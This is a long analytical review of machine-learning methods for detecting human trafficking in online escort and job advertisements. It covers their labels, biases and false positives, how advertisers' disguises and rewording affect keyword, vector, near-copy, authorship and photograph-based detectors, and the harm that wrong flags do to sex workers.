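Zhou and colleagues ran the finished classifier on their wider collection of job posts, and it marked about 11,000 as risky. Of these, 9,558 were for massage jobs. The collection contained 16,041 massage posts, so a rule that flagged every massage job and nothing else would flag about 87% of the posts the classifier marked as risky and about 4% of the others. If the two groups were equal in size, this rule would be right 91% of the time, which matches the best single models on the balanced sample. The comparison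 is rough because it uses the classifier's verdicts instead of the original labels. Still, much of what the classifier learned may be that massage businesses often share phone numbers with escort sites.

This could also explain some of the team's other findings. The classifier marked 44.6% of advertisements seeking only women as risky, compared with about 3.5% of those with no stated preference. Zhou and colleagues warn that false flags may fall most heavily on already stigmatised industries such as massage and modelling. They want a person to review every flag before anyone acts on it.

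Mismatched locations were of little use as a warning sign. The region of the job board, the advertised workplace and the phone number's area code all disagreed in 1.7% of risky posts and 2.6% of safe ones. Risky posts were much more common on boards that named no region, but that may only reflect which boards the team happened to collect.

Ten of the 20 job boards listed in the paper supplied only risky advertisements. Before the team removed duplicates, these boards accounted for 44% of the risky posts. A classifier could therefore classify many posts correctly by recognising the style of a website, without learning anything about recruiters. In the safe example, the beauty shop asks applicants to mention that they saw the advertisement on the New York Chinese Information Network.

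The same recruiter may also appear in both the training and the test data. Zhou and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which means they divided the advertisements into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. They had removed duplicate posts, but Moyo and colleagues found that recruiters often make small changes before they post again, so nearly identical advertisements could be in both the training and the test data. Keeping all advertisements with the same phone number in the same part would prevent this, but Zhou and colleagues don't report doing so.

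Advertisements from recruiters who never reuse a phone number enter the training data as safe, so the classifier learns to treat the way these recruiters write as innocent. The test can't reveal this because it counts the same advertisements as safe too. The team also didn't alter any advertisements to see whether new wording would get past the classifier, so the scores apply to recruiters who had no reason to avoid it.

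### Recruitment for scam compounds

Shared phone numbers on escort sites do little to help find people whom traffickers recruit for other kinds of exploitation. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published its latest *Global Report on Trafficking in Persons* on 30 November 2026, with data from 152 countries. According to the office's press release, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN report* (2026), 40% of the victims whom authorities detected in 2024 were trafficked for sexual exploitation, 38% for forced labour and 8% to commit crimes. Many in the last group are forced to defraud strangers online from scam compounds. These figures cover only detected victims, so they partly reflect what the authorities look for.

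The compounds are best documented in South-East Asia, but criminal groups in Africa, Latin America and South Asia have copied them. Some groups recruit their own workers, while others increasingly pay specialised trafficking networks to supply them. A few investigations found fees of $500 to $7,000 for each person delivered. The International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, warns that promises of legitimate work abroad lead hundreds of thousands of people a year into forced scam work (UN News, *Forced online scams*, 2026).

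These victims are often educated, speak several languages and have digital skills, according to ICAT (2026), the group that coordinates UN and other international agencies' work against trafficking. An offer aimed at them probably looks different from the invented restaurant advertisement. It may ask for qualifications, describe one skilled job and contain no spelling mistakes. Investigators who learned the signs from offers to cleaners and guards could easily miss it, as could a classifier trained mostly on advertisements for massage jobs.

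AI could make such offers easier to write. According to The Straits Times' *Traffickers increasingly target girls online, UN report finds* (2026), the UN report describes criminal networks as increasingly using AI and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) to recruit and manipulate victims. The article also lists social media, dating apps, online games and encrypted messaging among the technologies that traffickers use. Neither the article nor the press release gives a figure for how many recruiters use AI or write their advertisements with it. But a language model can easily correct spelling and supply a formal tone, so careless writing is likely to become a less useful sign of a deceptive advertisement.

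The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for verifying online job postings and flagging suspicious recruitment patterns, according to The Online Citizen's *UN report details grave abuses against people trafficked into scam centres* (2026). Calling the company can expose a false employer even when the advertisement is well written, but this takes an investigator's time and works only if the advertisement names a company.

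## Does a disguised advertisement mean trafficking?

Research on disguised advertisements often merges the claim that disguised advertisements are more likely to involve trafficking than undisguised ones with the claim that traffickers change their wording because police search for them with software. Either could be true without the other. Traffickers might disguise more phone numbers than independent escorts do only because they copy each other's listings. Or both groups might react to police software in the same way, in which case a disguise would not be evidence of coercion.

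### Advertisements from closed cases

*Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich, 2022) tested the first claim on advertisements from closed investigations. The team read case files from prosecutors and state police in California, Georgia, Texas and Nebraska, and judged whether the facts met the federal definition of trafficking, regardless of the charges. If a file lacked enough evidence, the team recorded the outcome as unknown. The labels therefore come from evidence outside the advertisements, which is rare in this field.

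This produced 1,263 escort advertisements, of which 964 came from trafficking, 108 did not, and 191 had an unknown outcome. The team coded over 250 features, grouped many of them, and tested 27 possible indicators. These indicators came from earlier research and from interviews and discussions with police, trafficking survivors and sex workers. The team analysed 323 massage advertisements separately because it could not read those case files itself.

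The table shows how often some of the indicators appeared in the escort advertisements. The last column gives odds ratios from a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each indicator while holding the others constant. If *p* is the probability of trafficking, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and an odds ratio of 2 means the indicator doubles the odds. The regression excluded cases with unknown outcomes.

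| Indicator | Trafficking | Not trafficking | Unknown | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised phone number | 20.4% | 3.7% | 21.5% | 12.7 |
| Ethnicity of the person advertised | 33.3% | 11.1% | 23.9% | 6.5 |
| Words suggesting youth | 42.6% | 34.3% | 36.3% | 5.8 |
| Assurances of trustworthiness | 25.9% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 5.7 |
| Several people in one listing | 11.8% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 3.1 (not significant) |
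| Stated age under 23 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 55.2% | 0.5 (not significant) |
| Words about travel, such as "new in town" | 34.3% | 61.1% | 65.8% | 0.3 |
| Available at all hours | 10.9% | 15.7% | 13.3% | 0.08 |

The first four indicators predicted trafficking, and a disguised phone number had the largest effect. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, reports in its summary, *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024), that a disguised number increased the likelihood of trafficking by almost 12 times. That figure refers to the odds, and the probability rose much less. In the raw data, about 98% of the advertisements with a disguised number and a known outcome involved trafficking, compared with 88% of those with no disguised number. The probability could not rise much because nearly all the advertisements in the sample came from trafficking cases.

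Several familiar red flags did not indicate trafficking. Trafficking was less likely in advertisements that mentioned travel or round-the-clock availability. Prices, rules for screening clients and listings for several people did not predict trafficking, and emojis were not useful predictors. Hundman and colleagues included movement between cities and several women in one listing among their indicators, although they looked for movement across groups of advertisements as well as in the wording. Among advertisements with pictures, people who looked suspiciously young appeared in 9% of those involving trafficking and 26% of the others, but the 26% represents only five advertisements.

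Sex workers in the study's discussion groups had offered innocent explanations for many of these signs. They said independent escorts tour to find more work, travel in pairs for safety, and describe themselves as new to attract customers. Lugo-Graulich concludes that the results usually supported their interpretations. Police, prosecutors and victim advocates were surprised that so many of their usual signs had failed.

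### How much rests on four advertisements

The result for disguised numbers depends on very few innocent cases. The 3.7% in the table is four advertisements out of 108. If investigators had cleared four more escorts who disguised their numbers, the percentage would have roughly doubled. The odds ratio of 12.7 has a published standard error of 11.8, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 79. A disguised number probably raises the odds in this sample, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 853 advertisements in the regression also came from only 75 cases, and advertisements from one case tend to resemble each other.

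The cases with unknown outcomes weaken the comparison further, because disguised numbers were as common among them as in the trafficking group. If none of these cases involved trafficking, the share of innocent advertisements with a disguised number would rise from 3.7% to 15%, not far below the 20.4% for trafficking. The true share is presumably between 3.7% and 15%.

Some of the regression's other estimates differ sharply from the raw percentages. Round-the-clock availability appeared in 11% of trafficking advertisements and 16% of the others. Despite this small difference, it was associated with more than 90% lower odds of trafficking in the regression. With so few innocent advertisements, the estimates may depend heavily on how the team weighted the data and which other indicators it included.

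Among massage advertisements, however, disguised numbers were no more common in those from trafficking cases (8.9%) than in the rest (9.8%). Lugo-Graulich suggests that massage businesses write their numbers normally because they want to look legitimate. Among the escort advertisements where the team knew the person's real age, 24% of those for adults had disguised numbers, compared with 11% of those for children. A search for disguised numbers would therefore miss a larger share of the advertisements for children, the victims police most want to find.

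Police knew about all the cases, and may already have been choosing advertisements by the same signs the study was testing. The team gives this warning about words suggesting youth, since officers look for them first. Most of the advertisements also date from before Backpage closed in 2018. Lugo-Graulich calls for a larger study with many more innocent advertisements, perhaps collected with sex workers' rights groups, and the National Institute of Justice also says the results need replication.

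### When a disguise becomes evidence

If the finding holds, a disguised phone number can help a police search even when a program cannot decode it. The program cannot use "two02 five55" to link the listing to others, but it may still detect that somebody has written a phone number strangely, which is itself an indicator. Recognising a disguise is also easier than undoing it. The models that Forman and Chambers tested usually found the right part of the page even when they misread the number.

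However, a disguise on its own is weak evidence of trafficking. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 advertisements involve trafficking and that disguises are as common as in the table. About 204 trafficking advertisements and 3,663 innocent ones would have a disguised number. If a program flagged all of them, 5% of its flags would be correct. If 5.5% of advertisements involved trafficking, the 2015 estimate cited earlier, 24% would be correct. In both cases the program would miss about four fifths of the trafficking advertisements.

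Combining indicators might help. In 2021 the Cardiff criminologist Giommoni and a colleague, Ikwu, searched roughly 17,000 advertisements for signs of trafficking. They found at least one sign in 81% and three or more in 1.7%, and no advertisement had more than four. They proposed using the count to quickly pick out suspicious cases for investigators to examine with better tools. Keeping only advertisements with three or more signs shortens the list to about 290, but these are more likely to involve trafficking only if the signs predict it, and several common ones did not in the American cases.

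Giommoni has since become more sceptical, and argued in 2024 that advertisements alone cannot identify trafficking. In the American study, investigators told Lugo-Graulich's team that nothing obvious in an advertisement distinguishes coercion from choice. The trafficker may dictate the text, the victim may post it, and the photograph may show someone else. The team accepts advertisements as leads and as supporting evidence in a case, but not as proof.

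### Labels made from opinions

Few researchers have access to case files, so many train their software on experts' opinions instead. The best-known example is Trafficking-10k, a set of about 10,000 escort advertisements from the United States and Canada. For *Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models*, Tong, Jones and colleagues (2017) drew the advertisements at random from a larger collection and gave them to three annotators. Two had at least five years' experience with trafficking, and the third had more than one year.

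For each advertisement, the annotators answered the question "In your opinion, would you consider this advertisement suspicious of human trafficking?" by choosing one of seven answers from "Certainly no" to "Certainly yes". The interface encouraged them to follow their intuition. On 1,000 advertisements that all three labelled, pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time. One police officer then labelled 500 of the advertisements and another labelled 100, and their agreement with the annotators averaged 62%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 among the annotators and 0.42 with the police.

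Tong and colleagues call the gap reasonable because police officers know only local advertisements. That may be part of the explanation, but even perfect agreement would not prove the labels right. People with similar training can share a mistaken belief, for example that "new in town" suggests trafficking. The annotators marked 3,257 advertisements, almost a third, as suspicious. If the true share of trafficking was near 5.5%, at least four fifths of these were innocent. A model trained on Trafficking-10k therefore learns what experts find suspicious.

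Other experts have disagreed far more. Lugo-Graulich recounts a 2016 study in which Alvari and colleagues asked a police officer and a trafficking survivor to label the same 150 advertisements. One marked 38 as trafficking and the other marked 139. They gave the same answer for only 35, fewer than a quarter. Lugo-Graulich also objects that researchers keep reusing Trafficking-10k, so any errors in it spread from one study to the next.

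**Bias in police labels.** Starting from police cases avoids some of these problems but creates others. Hundman and colleagues took their trafficking examples from police cases in particular places but chose their innocent examples at random from everywhere. A classifier could therefore separate the two by learning the names of cities where the team had police contacts. The trafficking examples also came from Backpage more often (about 52%, compared with 45% of the innocent ones), a gap far too large to be chance in a set of 601,051 advertisements.

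The team's remedies were to remove clues such as place names from the text, or to choose additional innocent examples that matched the trafficking ones in location and website. It also tried to keep copied text and related advertisements together when it divided the data for training and testing. These steps could not correct the labels, and some of the randomly chosen "innocent" groups may have involved trafficking.

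Disguised phone numbers could add another bias, because Hundman and colleagues found many of their trafficking examples by searching for phone numbers. That search misses advertisements whose numbers the extractor could not read, whereas a random sample includes them. A classifier trained on this data might learn that a disguised number is a sign that an advertisement does not involve trafficking, the opposite of what Lugo-Graulich found. Lugo-Graulich's team also used phone numbers to retrieve advertisements missing from the case files, so it may have undercounted disguises too.

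### Do traffickers react to classifiers?

Researchers assert the second claim, that traffickers change their wording because of detection software, much more often than they measure it. Tong and colleagues write that traffickers know police search for keywords and "move to new keywords to blend in", but they cite no source for this and do not compare advertisements from different dates. Hundman and colleagues describe the field as "notoriously dynamic and adversarial", with signals that constantly evolve, but they do not measure the change either. The emoji studies described earlier inferred a changing code from advertisements collected in a single month, or from words that appear in similar contexts.

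Lugo-Graulich's team assumed a motive when it defined a disguised number as any number altered "to evade web scrapers and police detection". The people who coded the advertisements could see the odd spelling but not the reason for it. The team is more careful when it interprets its results, writing only that traffickers may use disguises for this purpose.

There is better evidence that traffickers try to avoid the police in general. Investigators described closed chat groups in which pimps and sex workers exchange advice on evading law enforcement. After Backpage closed, police noticed stricter screening of customers and a move to social media and private messages. These accounts come from memory, and the changes have other possible causes, including a new law, the loss of the main website and higher advertising costs. None of the accounts shows an advertiser rewriting a listing because a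 classifier had flagged the previous one.

To show that a detector caused advertisers to change their wording, researchers would need to follow the same advertisers before and after police adopted it, and compare them with similar advertisers whom it did not affect. If only the first group changed its wording, and the changes involved the features that the detector used, the detector would be the likely cause. No published study appears to have done this. It would be difficult because police rarely disclose which features their software uses, and advertisers who change their phone number and wording at the same time look like new advertisers.

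Copying makes the task harder. Survivors told Lugo-Graulich's team that advertisers often copy one another, especially when a feature of a listing seems to bring in business. One person might disguise a number to defeat a search tool, and hundreds of others might then copy the style without knowing the tool exists. The disguise would spread just as it would if they were all reacting to the tool.

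### Other reasons for a disguise

Some advertisers disguise their phone numbers because of a website's rules. *This Tech Startup Is Helping the Cops Track Sex Workers Online* (Grant, 2015) reports that advertisers were usually prohibited from typing out their phone numbers, so they might add extra characters or spaces. In such cases, they were trying to get past the website's own filter. Such rules would make disguises more common on some sites than on others. The regression results in Lugo-Graulich's study include no term for the website, so part of the effect of a disguised number could reflect where traffickers advertised.

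Survivors told Lugo-Graulich's team that advertisers avoid the word "dollars" so that nobody flags the listing as an offer of sex for money. Selling sex is illegal in nearly all of the United States, so an adult who works alone has the same reason as a trafficker to write "roses" instead of "dollars" and to keep a phone number out of a police database.

A sex worker may also disguise an advertisement to hide from an abusive former partner, or from family who do not know about the work. *Why online advertising matters for sex worker safety*, by the British charity National Ugly Mugs, explains that one person may post several advertisements because she is touring, and that many sex workers use pseudonyms to protect themselves. Software that links advertisements could easily mistake such a person for an operator controlling several women. In the American cases, advertisers had hidden the face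 in 42% of the innocent advertisements with photographs and 21% of the trafficking ones. Only 19 of the innocent advertisements had photographs, so the difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the belief of survivors and investigators that a hidden face suggests trafficking.

Other odd features are just style. The sex workers in the study described emojis as a marketing tool, and Lugo-Graulich adds that emojis help advertisers stay within character limits. An emoji between the digits of a phone number may be decoration, a disguise or both.

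### What a wrong flag does

In a briefing for Scottish police researchers, Kjellgren (2023) warns that analysing escort advertisements is very prone to false positives when police use it to look for new cases, and can exaggerate the number of victims and criminal networks. Kjellgren accepts that the method can help an investigation already under way if officers check the results against other sources.

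A wrong flag can harm someone before the police contact them. Rescue Forensics, the company in Grant's article, archived advertisements for sexual services and sold police access to them. It said it could match photographs from deleted advertisements to people's social media profiles. Someone who had advertised legally or briefly and then stopped could remain identifiable to the police for years.

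Brown interviewed 21 sex workers, academics and members of sex workers' rights groups about AI in policing. The interviewees expected AI to continue a long history of anti-trafficking measures that hurt sex workers, particularly those who are migrants, transgender or from racial minorities. Lugo-Graulich's results give a specific reason for concern about race. Naming the advertised person's ethnicity was one of the four indicators that predicted trafficking, so a classifier that used it would direct more police attention to people who mention their ethnicity to attract customers.

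Standard tests of fairness do not settle whether this is acceptable. Demographic parity requires a program to flag the same share of every group, while equalized odds requires equal recall and equal false positive rates across groups. *Towards Better Fairness Metrics for Counter-Human Trafficking AI Initiatives*, a 2024 workshop paper, applied both tests to existing detectors and questioned whether either suits a field where trafficking itself may affect some groups more than others. It proposes that developers work with the people affected to decide what fairness means. Equalized odds also has a practical problem, because calculating a false positive rate requires knowing which advertisements are innocent.

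Sex workers have also objected to simple checklists. *Sex Workers As Collateral Damage, Once Again*, by the British sex workers' collective SWARM, criticises the Sex Trafficking Identification Matrix, a list of risk indicators meant to help police tell traffickers' advertisements from those of independent workers. SWARM argues that research which leaves out sex workers misreads their advertisements, and that a tool for more police intervention endangers them. Police intervention can also harm trafficking victims. Victim advocates told Lugo-Graulich's team that prosecutors often charge victims with trafficking offences for posting an advertisement, even if someone forced them to.

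### Why nobody can measure evasion well

To measure evasion, researchers would need to know how many trafficking advertisements a detector misses because of a disguise. But undetected crimes are difficult to identify, as *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026), a thesis on linking advertisements, points out. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025) says that an advertisement may come from a trafficking victim, a voluntary sex worker or a scammer, and that no large, verifiable set of labels distinguishes them.

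Without such labels, researchers cannot tell from the number of flagged advertisements alone why that number changed. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 advertisements in January and 700 in June. Traffickers may have learned to avoid it, moved to another website or been arrested. Or independent escorts may have stopped using a phrase that the detector wrongly treated as suspicious, in which case the detector has become more accurate.

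There are some small sets of confirmed cases. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* uses 164 job advertisements that anti-slavery organisations had traced to forced labour through their own casework. Zhou and colleagues got many more examples by using shared phone numbers as labels, but a shared number does not confirm trafficking. Even confirmed cases leave out the traffickers who matter most here, those whose disguise works so well that they never appear in a case file. The roughly 197 trafficking advertisements with disguised numbers in Lugo-Graulich's study all belong to cases that investigators found despite the disguise.

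Researchers can, however, test how a detector responds to a disguise without knowing who wrote the advertisement. They can take an advertisement that the detector flags, change its wording while keeping its meaning, and check whether the detector still flags it. This measures how easily a disguise could evade the detector, but not how often traffickers use one.

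## Which detection methods survive a change of wording?

An advertiser can escape some detectors by respelling one word, but must take new photographs to escape others. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on advertisements as people wrote them, not on reworded copies, so the scores only partly show which methods survive rewording. To judge that, we also need to know what each method uses as its input. The table starts with the method that is easiest to escape.

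| Method | Input | Output | What an advertiser must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | One advertisement | The listed words it contains | The spelling of a few words |
| Word vectors | One advertisement | A verdict of "suspicious" or "not suspicious" | Key words, to forms missing from the training texts |
| Near-copy search | A collection | Groups that share a template | Much of the phrasing |
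| Authorship model | Two or more advertisements | An estimate of whether they share an author | Writing habits, and probably names and places |
| Image fingerprints | Photographs | Advertisements with matching pictures | The photographs |

Keyword lists and word vectors are used here to judge individual advertisements. The other methods link advertisements to each other, which is different from judging them.

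### Keyword lists

A keyword program checks an advertisement against a list of words and reports the matches. For the study that produced the Trafficking-10k labels, Tong and colleagues used 108 words that police officers strongly associated with trafficking. They trained simple classifiers to predict the annotators' verdicts from these words alone. The logistic regression classifier had a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 46.8%, so it missed more than half of the advertisements the annotators had judged suspicious, even though no one had yet tried to evade it.

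The team also had a program pick the 108 most informative words from the data. These did worse than the police list, with a precision of 60.0% and a recall of 36.1%, so the officers' knowledge was useful. But the annotators were trafficking specialists too, and may have marked advertisements as suspicious because they noticed the words on the police list, in which case the scores overstate how well that list works.

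Tong and colleagues give the example of "cash" written as "@a$h", which a list containing only "cash" would miss. Police can add the new spelling only after somebody notices it.

### Word vectors

Tong and colleagues tried to solve the spelling problem with word vectors, as in the emoji research described earlier. A word vector is a list of numbers, and words with similar surroundings have similar vectors. "Cash" and "@a$h" should get similar vectors even though they share few characters. The vectors were learned with skip-gram, a method that trains a small network to predict the words near a given word.

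This works only for words that appeared in the training texts. Ready-made vectors trained on Wikipedia covered 49.7% of the words in Trafficking-10k, while vectors the team trained on a million other escort advertisements covered 94.9%. A spelling that appeared only a few times can still have a poor vector, because there are too few neighbouring words to place it accurately.

The vectors were the first stage of the team's Human Trafficking Deep Network. One part of the network processes the words in order and condenses them into a list of numbers that summarizes them. Another part does the same for up to five photographs. The network then multiplies every number in the text summary by every number in the image summary to detect combinations of the two. A final part classifies the advertisement as suspicious or not.

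The table compares it with simpler models. Weighted accuracy is the average of the share of suspicious advertisements that a model flags and the share of unsuspicious ones that it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%. The keyword and averaged-vector rows show results for logistic regression.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 police keywords | 75.5% | 46.8% | 57.8% | 69.9% |
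| Average of the word vectors | 79.2% | 50.6% | 61.7% | 72.2% |
| Deep Network, text only | 69.8% | 62.3% | 65.8% | 74.5% |
| Deep Network, text and images | 71.4% | 62.2% | 66.5% | 75.3% |

The full network found about a third more of the suspicious advertisements than the keyword model did, with slightly lower precision. Only a small part of this gain came from the vectors, since replacing the keywords with averaged vectors in the same kind of model raised recall by less than four percentage points. Adding the photographs to the text made almost no difference. Human annotators had an F1 score of 73.7%, well above the network's.

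Two years later, Wang, Laber and colleagues (2019), in *Sex Trafficking Detection with Ordinal Regression Neural Networks*, beat the Deep Network using text alone. Their model also started from word vectors, but it predicted a rating on the annotators' seven-step scale instead of a yes or no. When the team reduced its predictions to two classes, weighted accuracy was 77.2%. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Wang and colleagues used a larger version of Trafficking-10k and averaged ten test runs, while Tong and colleagues used a single run.

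A much simpler model in the same study scored slightly better on this measure, at 78.1%. It used word counts and a form of logistic regression instead of vectors. So on unaltered advertisements, counting words works about as well as representing their context. Any advantage of vectors should appear when advertisers change their spelling, but neither study tested that separately.

An advertiser can still hide a word from a model that uses word vectors by inventing a new spelling after the model is trained. The model has no vector for the new spelling, so it misses the word, as a keyword list would. Tong and colleagues acknowledged that the vectors would need retraining as the language changed. They planned to build word vectors from characters instead, hoping that new disguises would then matter less.

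Vectors can also help keep a keyword list up to date. Wang and colleagues looked up the neighbours of emojis already linked to trafficking and proposed the unfamiliar neighbours as leads. Freeman and colleagues later looked up the neighbours of the crown emoji.

### Near-copies

Respelling a word does less to hide an advertisement if the rest of the text still identifies it. In *InfoShield*, Lee, Vajiac and colleagues (2021) search for groups of nearly identical advertisements. They reason that a trafficker who controls several people often writes the advertisements for all of them and reuses the wording.

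InfoShield begins with a rough sort. It picks out the most distinctive phrases in each text, up to five words long, and puts texts that share one into the same group. It then looks for templates within each group. A template is a text with gaps, and InfoShield accepts one only if it shortens the total description of the data. The quantity to minimise is

*C* = *C*(*M*) + *C*(*D* | *M*),

where *C*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to write down the templates, and *C*(*D* | *M*) is the number needed to write down the advertisements once the templates are known.

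Take three invented advertisements:

- Sweet and friendly Rose is in town until Friday night
- Sweet and friendly Amber is in town until Sunday night
- Sweet and friendly Jade is in town until Monday night

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,024 words, so identifying a word takes 10 bits. Writing out each advertisement separately takes 101 bits, 100 for its ten words and 1 to record that it uses no template, so all three take 303 bits.

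The template "Sweet and friendly \* is in town until \* night" has eight fixed words, which take 80 bits. Another 17 bits record its length and gaps. Each advertisement then needs 20 bits for the two words in its gaps and about 23 for bookkeeping. The total is 97 + 3 × 43, or about 225 bits. This is less than 303, so InfoShield would treat the three as near-copies.

An advertisement stays in its group if the advertiser changes "friendly" to "fr1endly". Recording the change takes about 13 bits, 10 for the new word and 3 for its position, and the template still saves space. In this example, an advertisement can differ from the template in up to four of the fixed words and remain in the group. With a fifth change, writing the text out in full takes fewer bits than using the template, so the advertisement drops out of the group.

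A complete rewrite escapes detection immediately. "Amber, warm and easy-going, visiting through Sunday" takes 71 bits to encode by itself and more than 100 with the template, although it tells a customer much the same thing as the original.

InfoShield needs no labelled examples. Lee and colleagues tested it by counting every advertisement that fitted a template as flagged, then comparing the flags with the labels in Trafficking-10k. Precision was 84.8% and recall was 50.7%. The Human Trafficking Deep Network found more of the suspicious advertisements but also raised more false flags. Lee and colleagues prefer high precision because police rarely have time to pursue every case and have abandoned earlier tools that raised too many false alarms.

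The researchers also found a serious fault in the labels. About 12% of the advertisements in Trafficking-10k were exact duplicates of others, and 40% of these duplicates had conflicting labels. A program that uses only the text cannot match two opposite labels on identical advertisements.

On a second collection, with 157,258 advertisements, InfoShield's precision was 85.4% and its recall 99.8%. This collection suits the method unusually well, because its trafficking examples apparently came from 96 massage businesses whose advertisements experts had already grouped. InfoShield found nearly all of these advertisements but often grouped them differently from the experts, scoring 43.1 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

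InfoShield has to process a whole collection at once, but police receive new advertisements every day. Its follow-up, *DeltaShield* (Vajiac, Lee and colleagues, 2023), processes new advertisements in batches. It compares each one with the existing templates, makes a new template if none fits, and updates the old ones from time to time to follow gradual changes. Its rough groups were almost identical to those InfoShield made from the full collection.

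Updating a template could help detect advertisers who change their wording gradually, because the template can change with the ads. An advertiser who rewrites the whole text at once would still escape detection. Vajiac and colleagues prefer near-copy search to trained classifiers, partly because they argue that the features classifiers learn soon go out of date. They don't measure how quickly this happens or compare it with how quickly templates go out of date.

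Near-copy search also picks up spam. Vajiac and colleagues describe "escort spam", which scripts generate in bulk and which advertises no real person. Nobody knows its purpose. Nair, Liu and colleagues mention two guesses in *T-NET* (2024): campaigners post it to discourage buyers, or traffickers post it to confuse investigators. If traffickers post it, they can mislead the software without disguising their own advertisements.

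T-Net is meant to distinguish between trafficking, spam and independent sex work. It starts with InfoShield's groups of advertisements and connects any that share a phone number, email address or social media name. If an advertiser rewrites a text but keeps the phone number, InfoShield may put the two versions in separate groups, but T-Net can still connect them. It then classifies each group using the groups connected to it and features such as its size, the number of people advertised and the distance between locations.

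Nair and colleagues report an average improvement of 7% in F1 score over other methods. But the training labels were poor. They came from simple rules, such as labelling a group as trafficking if it advertised at least four people. On the real advertisements, these rules produced a label in only about 11% of cases, and about 53% of those labels were correct.

### Writing style

Saxena and colleagues criticise near-copy search because it cannot connect paraphrased advertisements. They tried instead to recognise the author by habits of spelling, punctuation and emoji use, which may persist when the message changes. Linking advertisements by these habits does not require a phone number.

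IDTraffickers, a dataset of Backpage advertisements, groups the advertisements by shared phone numbers and treats each group as one author, or "vendor". It includes only vendors with at least five advertisements, which leaves 87,595 unique texts from 5,244 vendors. It then masks phone numbers, email addresses, ages, dates and links so that a model cannot use them to identify the vendor.

In one test, models had to match each advertisement to its vendor from a list of known vendors. The best standard model scored a macro-F1 of 0.8656. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each vendor, so a vendor with five advertisements counts as much as one with hundreds.

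New vendors appear every day, so a fixed list of vendors is of little use, and the team also tried a search. The model turned each advertisement into a vector representing its style, and the program returned the advertisements whose vectors were closest to that of the one being searched. The first result came from the right vendor 97% of the time, compared with 32% before the model had trained on escort advertisements. R-precision was 0.8852. For a vendor with 20 other advertisements in the collection, this is the share of the top 20 results that belong to that vendor.

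These results are strong, but the model may have relied partly on details other than style. Saxena and colleagues also tried to mask the names of escorts and places, but gave up because the software made too many mistakes. A model could therefore do well by associating the name "Amber" and a particular airport with one vendor. Near-copies may also have helped, because the team removed only exact duplicates. A text with one changed word still counted as unique, and its near-copy could be in the training data.

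The search test was also easier than a real investigation. The program searched the same advertisements that the model had trained on, so the only vendors it could correctly find were already in the training data. Every advertisement in the dataset also had a readable phone number, because the labels depended on those numbers. Police need authorship methods most for advertisements without a readable number, and the writers of those advertisements may have different habits.

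### Language models for pairs of advertisements

Freeman and colleagues trained language models from scratch on a much larger scale, using 19.8 million different texts. Unlike a fixed word vector, a language model's representation of a word depends on the words around it. The model also splits unfamiliar words into pieces. A new spelling therefore still gives it some information, unless the advertiser uses characters that were not in its training data.

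The team first trained the model to predict hidden pieces of each text. They then trained it on four million sets of three texts. In each set, two texts came from the same cluster of linked advertisements, and the third came from a different cluster but shared some vocabulary with the first. This training moved the vectors of the two related texts together and pushed the third away, so the model had to learn more than which words the texts shared.

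Freeman and colleagues tested how well their models identified pairs of texts with a common author. They used a million pairs, and in 200,000 of them both texts came from the same cluster. They compared their models with BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, general-purpose language models that they had adapted to escort advertisements using the same sets of three. Their own models did better on accuracy, recall, F1 and the area under the ROC curve, and the improvement in recall was particularly large.

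Accuracy is less informative here because 80% of the pairs were unrelated. Simple word counts, weighted towards rare words, were surprisingly accurate but recognised fewer of the related pairs. They beat two ready-made sentence-comparison models that had not been trained on escort advertisements. Adapting a model to this kind of text brought much of the benefit, and training one from scratch added less.

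The test comes closer than most to measuring whether a method survives a change of wording. It always compares two different texts, and the team puts texts in the same cluster if they appear with the same photograph. The model therefore learned which different texts tend to accompany the same photographs. Many of these texts may differ by only an emoji or two, though, and the team doesn't report separate results for small edits and complete rewrites.

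Other features of the test may have raised the scores. The first stage of training included all the test texts, and Freeman and colleagues don't report excluding the clusters they used for later training from the test. But some answers counted as wrong may be right, because an operator who changes both text and photographs appears in the data as two authors.

### Photographs

Image fingerprints, the perceptual hashes described earlier, don't depend on the text, so they can link two advertisements even when the wording and phone number differ.

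Freeman and colleagues say the connections missed without photographs cast some doubt on the labels in IDTraffickers. A vendor with two phones may appear there as two people, and if a model correctly recognised the common author, that would count as an error.

Rewriting a text takes minutes, but taking new photographs is more work, and customers may expect to meet the person in the picture. An advertiser can avoid this work by copying someone else's photographs, which also creates false links between unrelated advertisements.

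Freeman and colleagues used their language model to remove false links and break up giant components, like the one described earlier, in a public dataset of ten million advertisements. They compared the texts on either side of each link and removed the link if the texts were too different. A stricter threshold produced more, smaller groups.

Requiring similar wording can remove good links as well as bad ones. Photographs are most useful for connecting advertisements with different wording, and this filter cuts those connections first. An operator who rewrites every text but keeps the same pictures could escape detection. Freeman and colleagues show that the large clusters break up, but without a confirmed list of operators they could not tell which of the broken links were false.

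Saxena's thesis, *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, introduces MATCHED, a dataset of escort advertisements from seven American cities, and trains a model on both the text and the visual style of the photographs. The thesis reports that combining the two improved the recognition of both known and new vendors. A model of visual style could in principle link two different photographs, for example by a shared background or lighting, which a fingerprint cannot do. The thesis still lists changing criminal behaviour among the difficulties.

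### What a link can show

These methods can at most suggest that advertisements have a common operator. Near-copies may come from advertisers who copied a successful listing, and matching photographs may be stolen. Two advertisements with the same style may come from one person who writes for several independent escorts. A common operator is more likely when different kinds of evidence agree, especially if they include a shared phone number.

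None of this shows coercion, which happens outside the advertisement. A trafficker, an agency and two friends who share a phone can all produce the same pattern of links. Freeman and colleagues therefore use their model only to judge whether advertisements share an author, not to predict trafficking.

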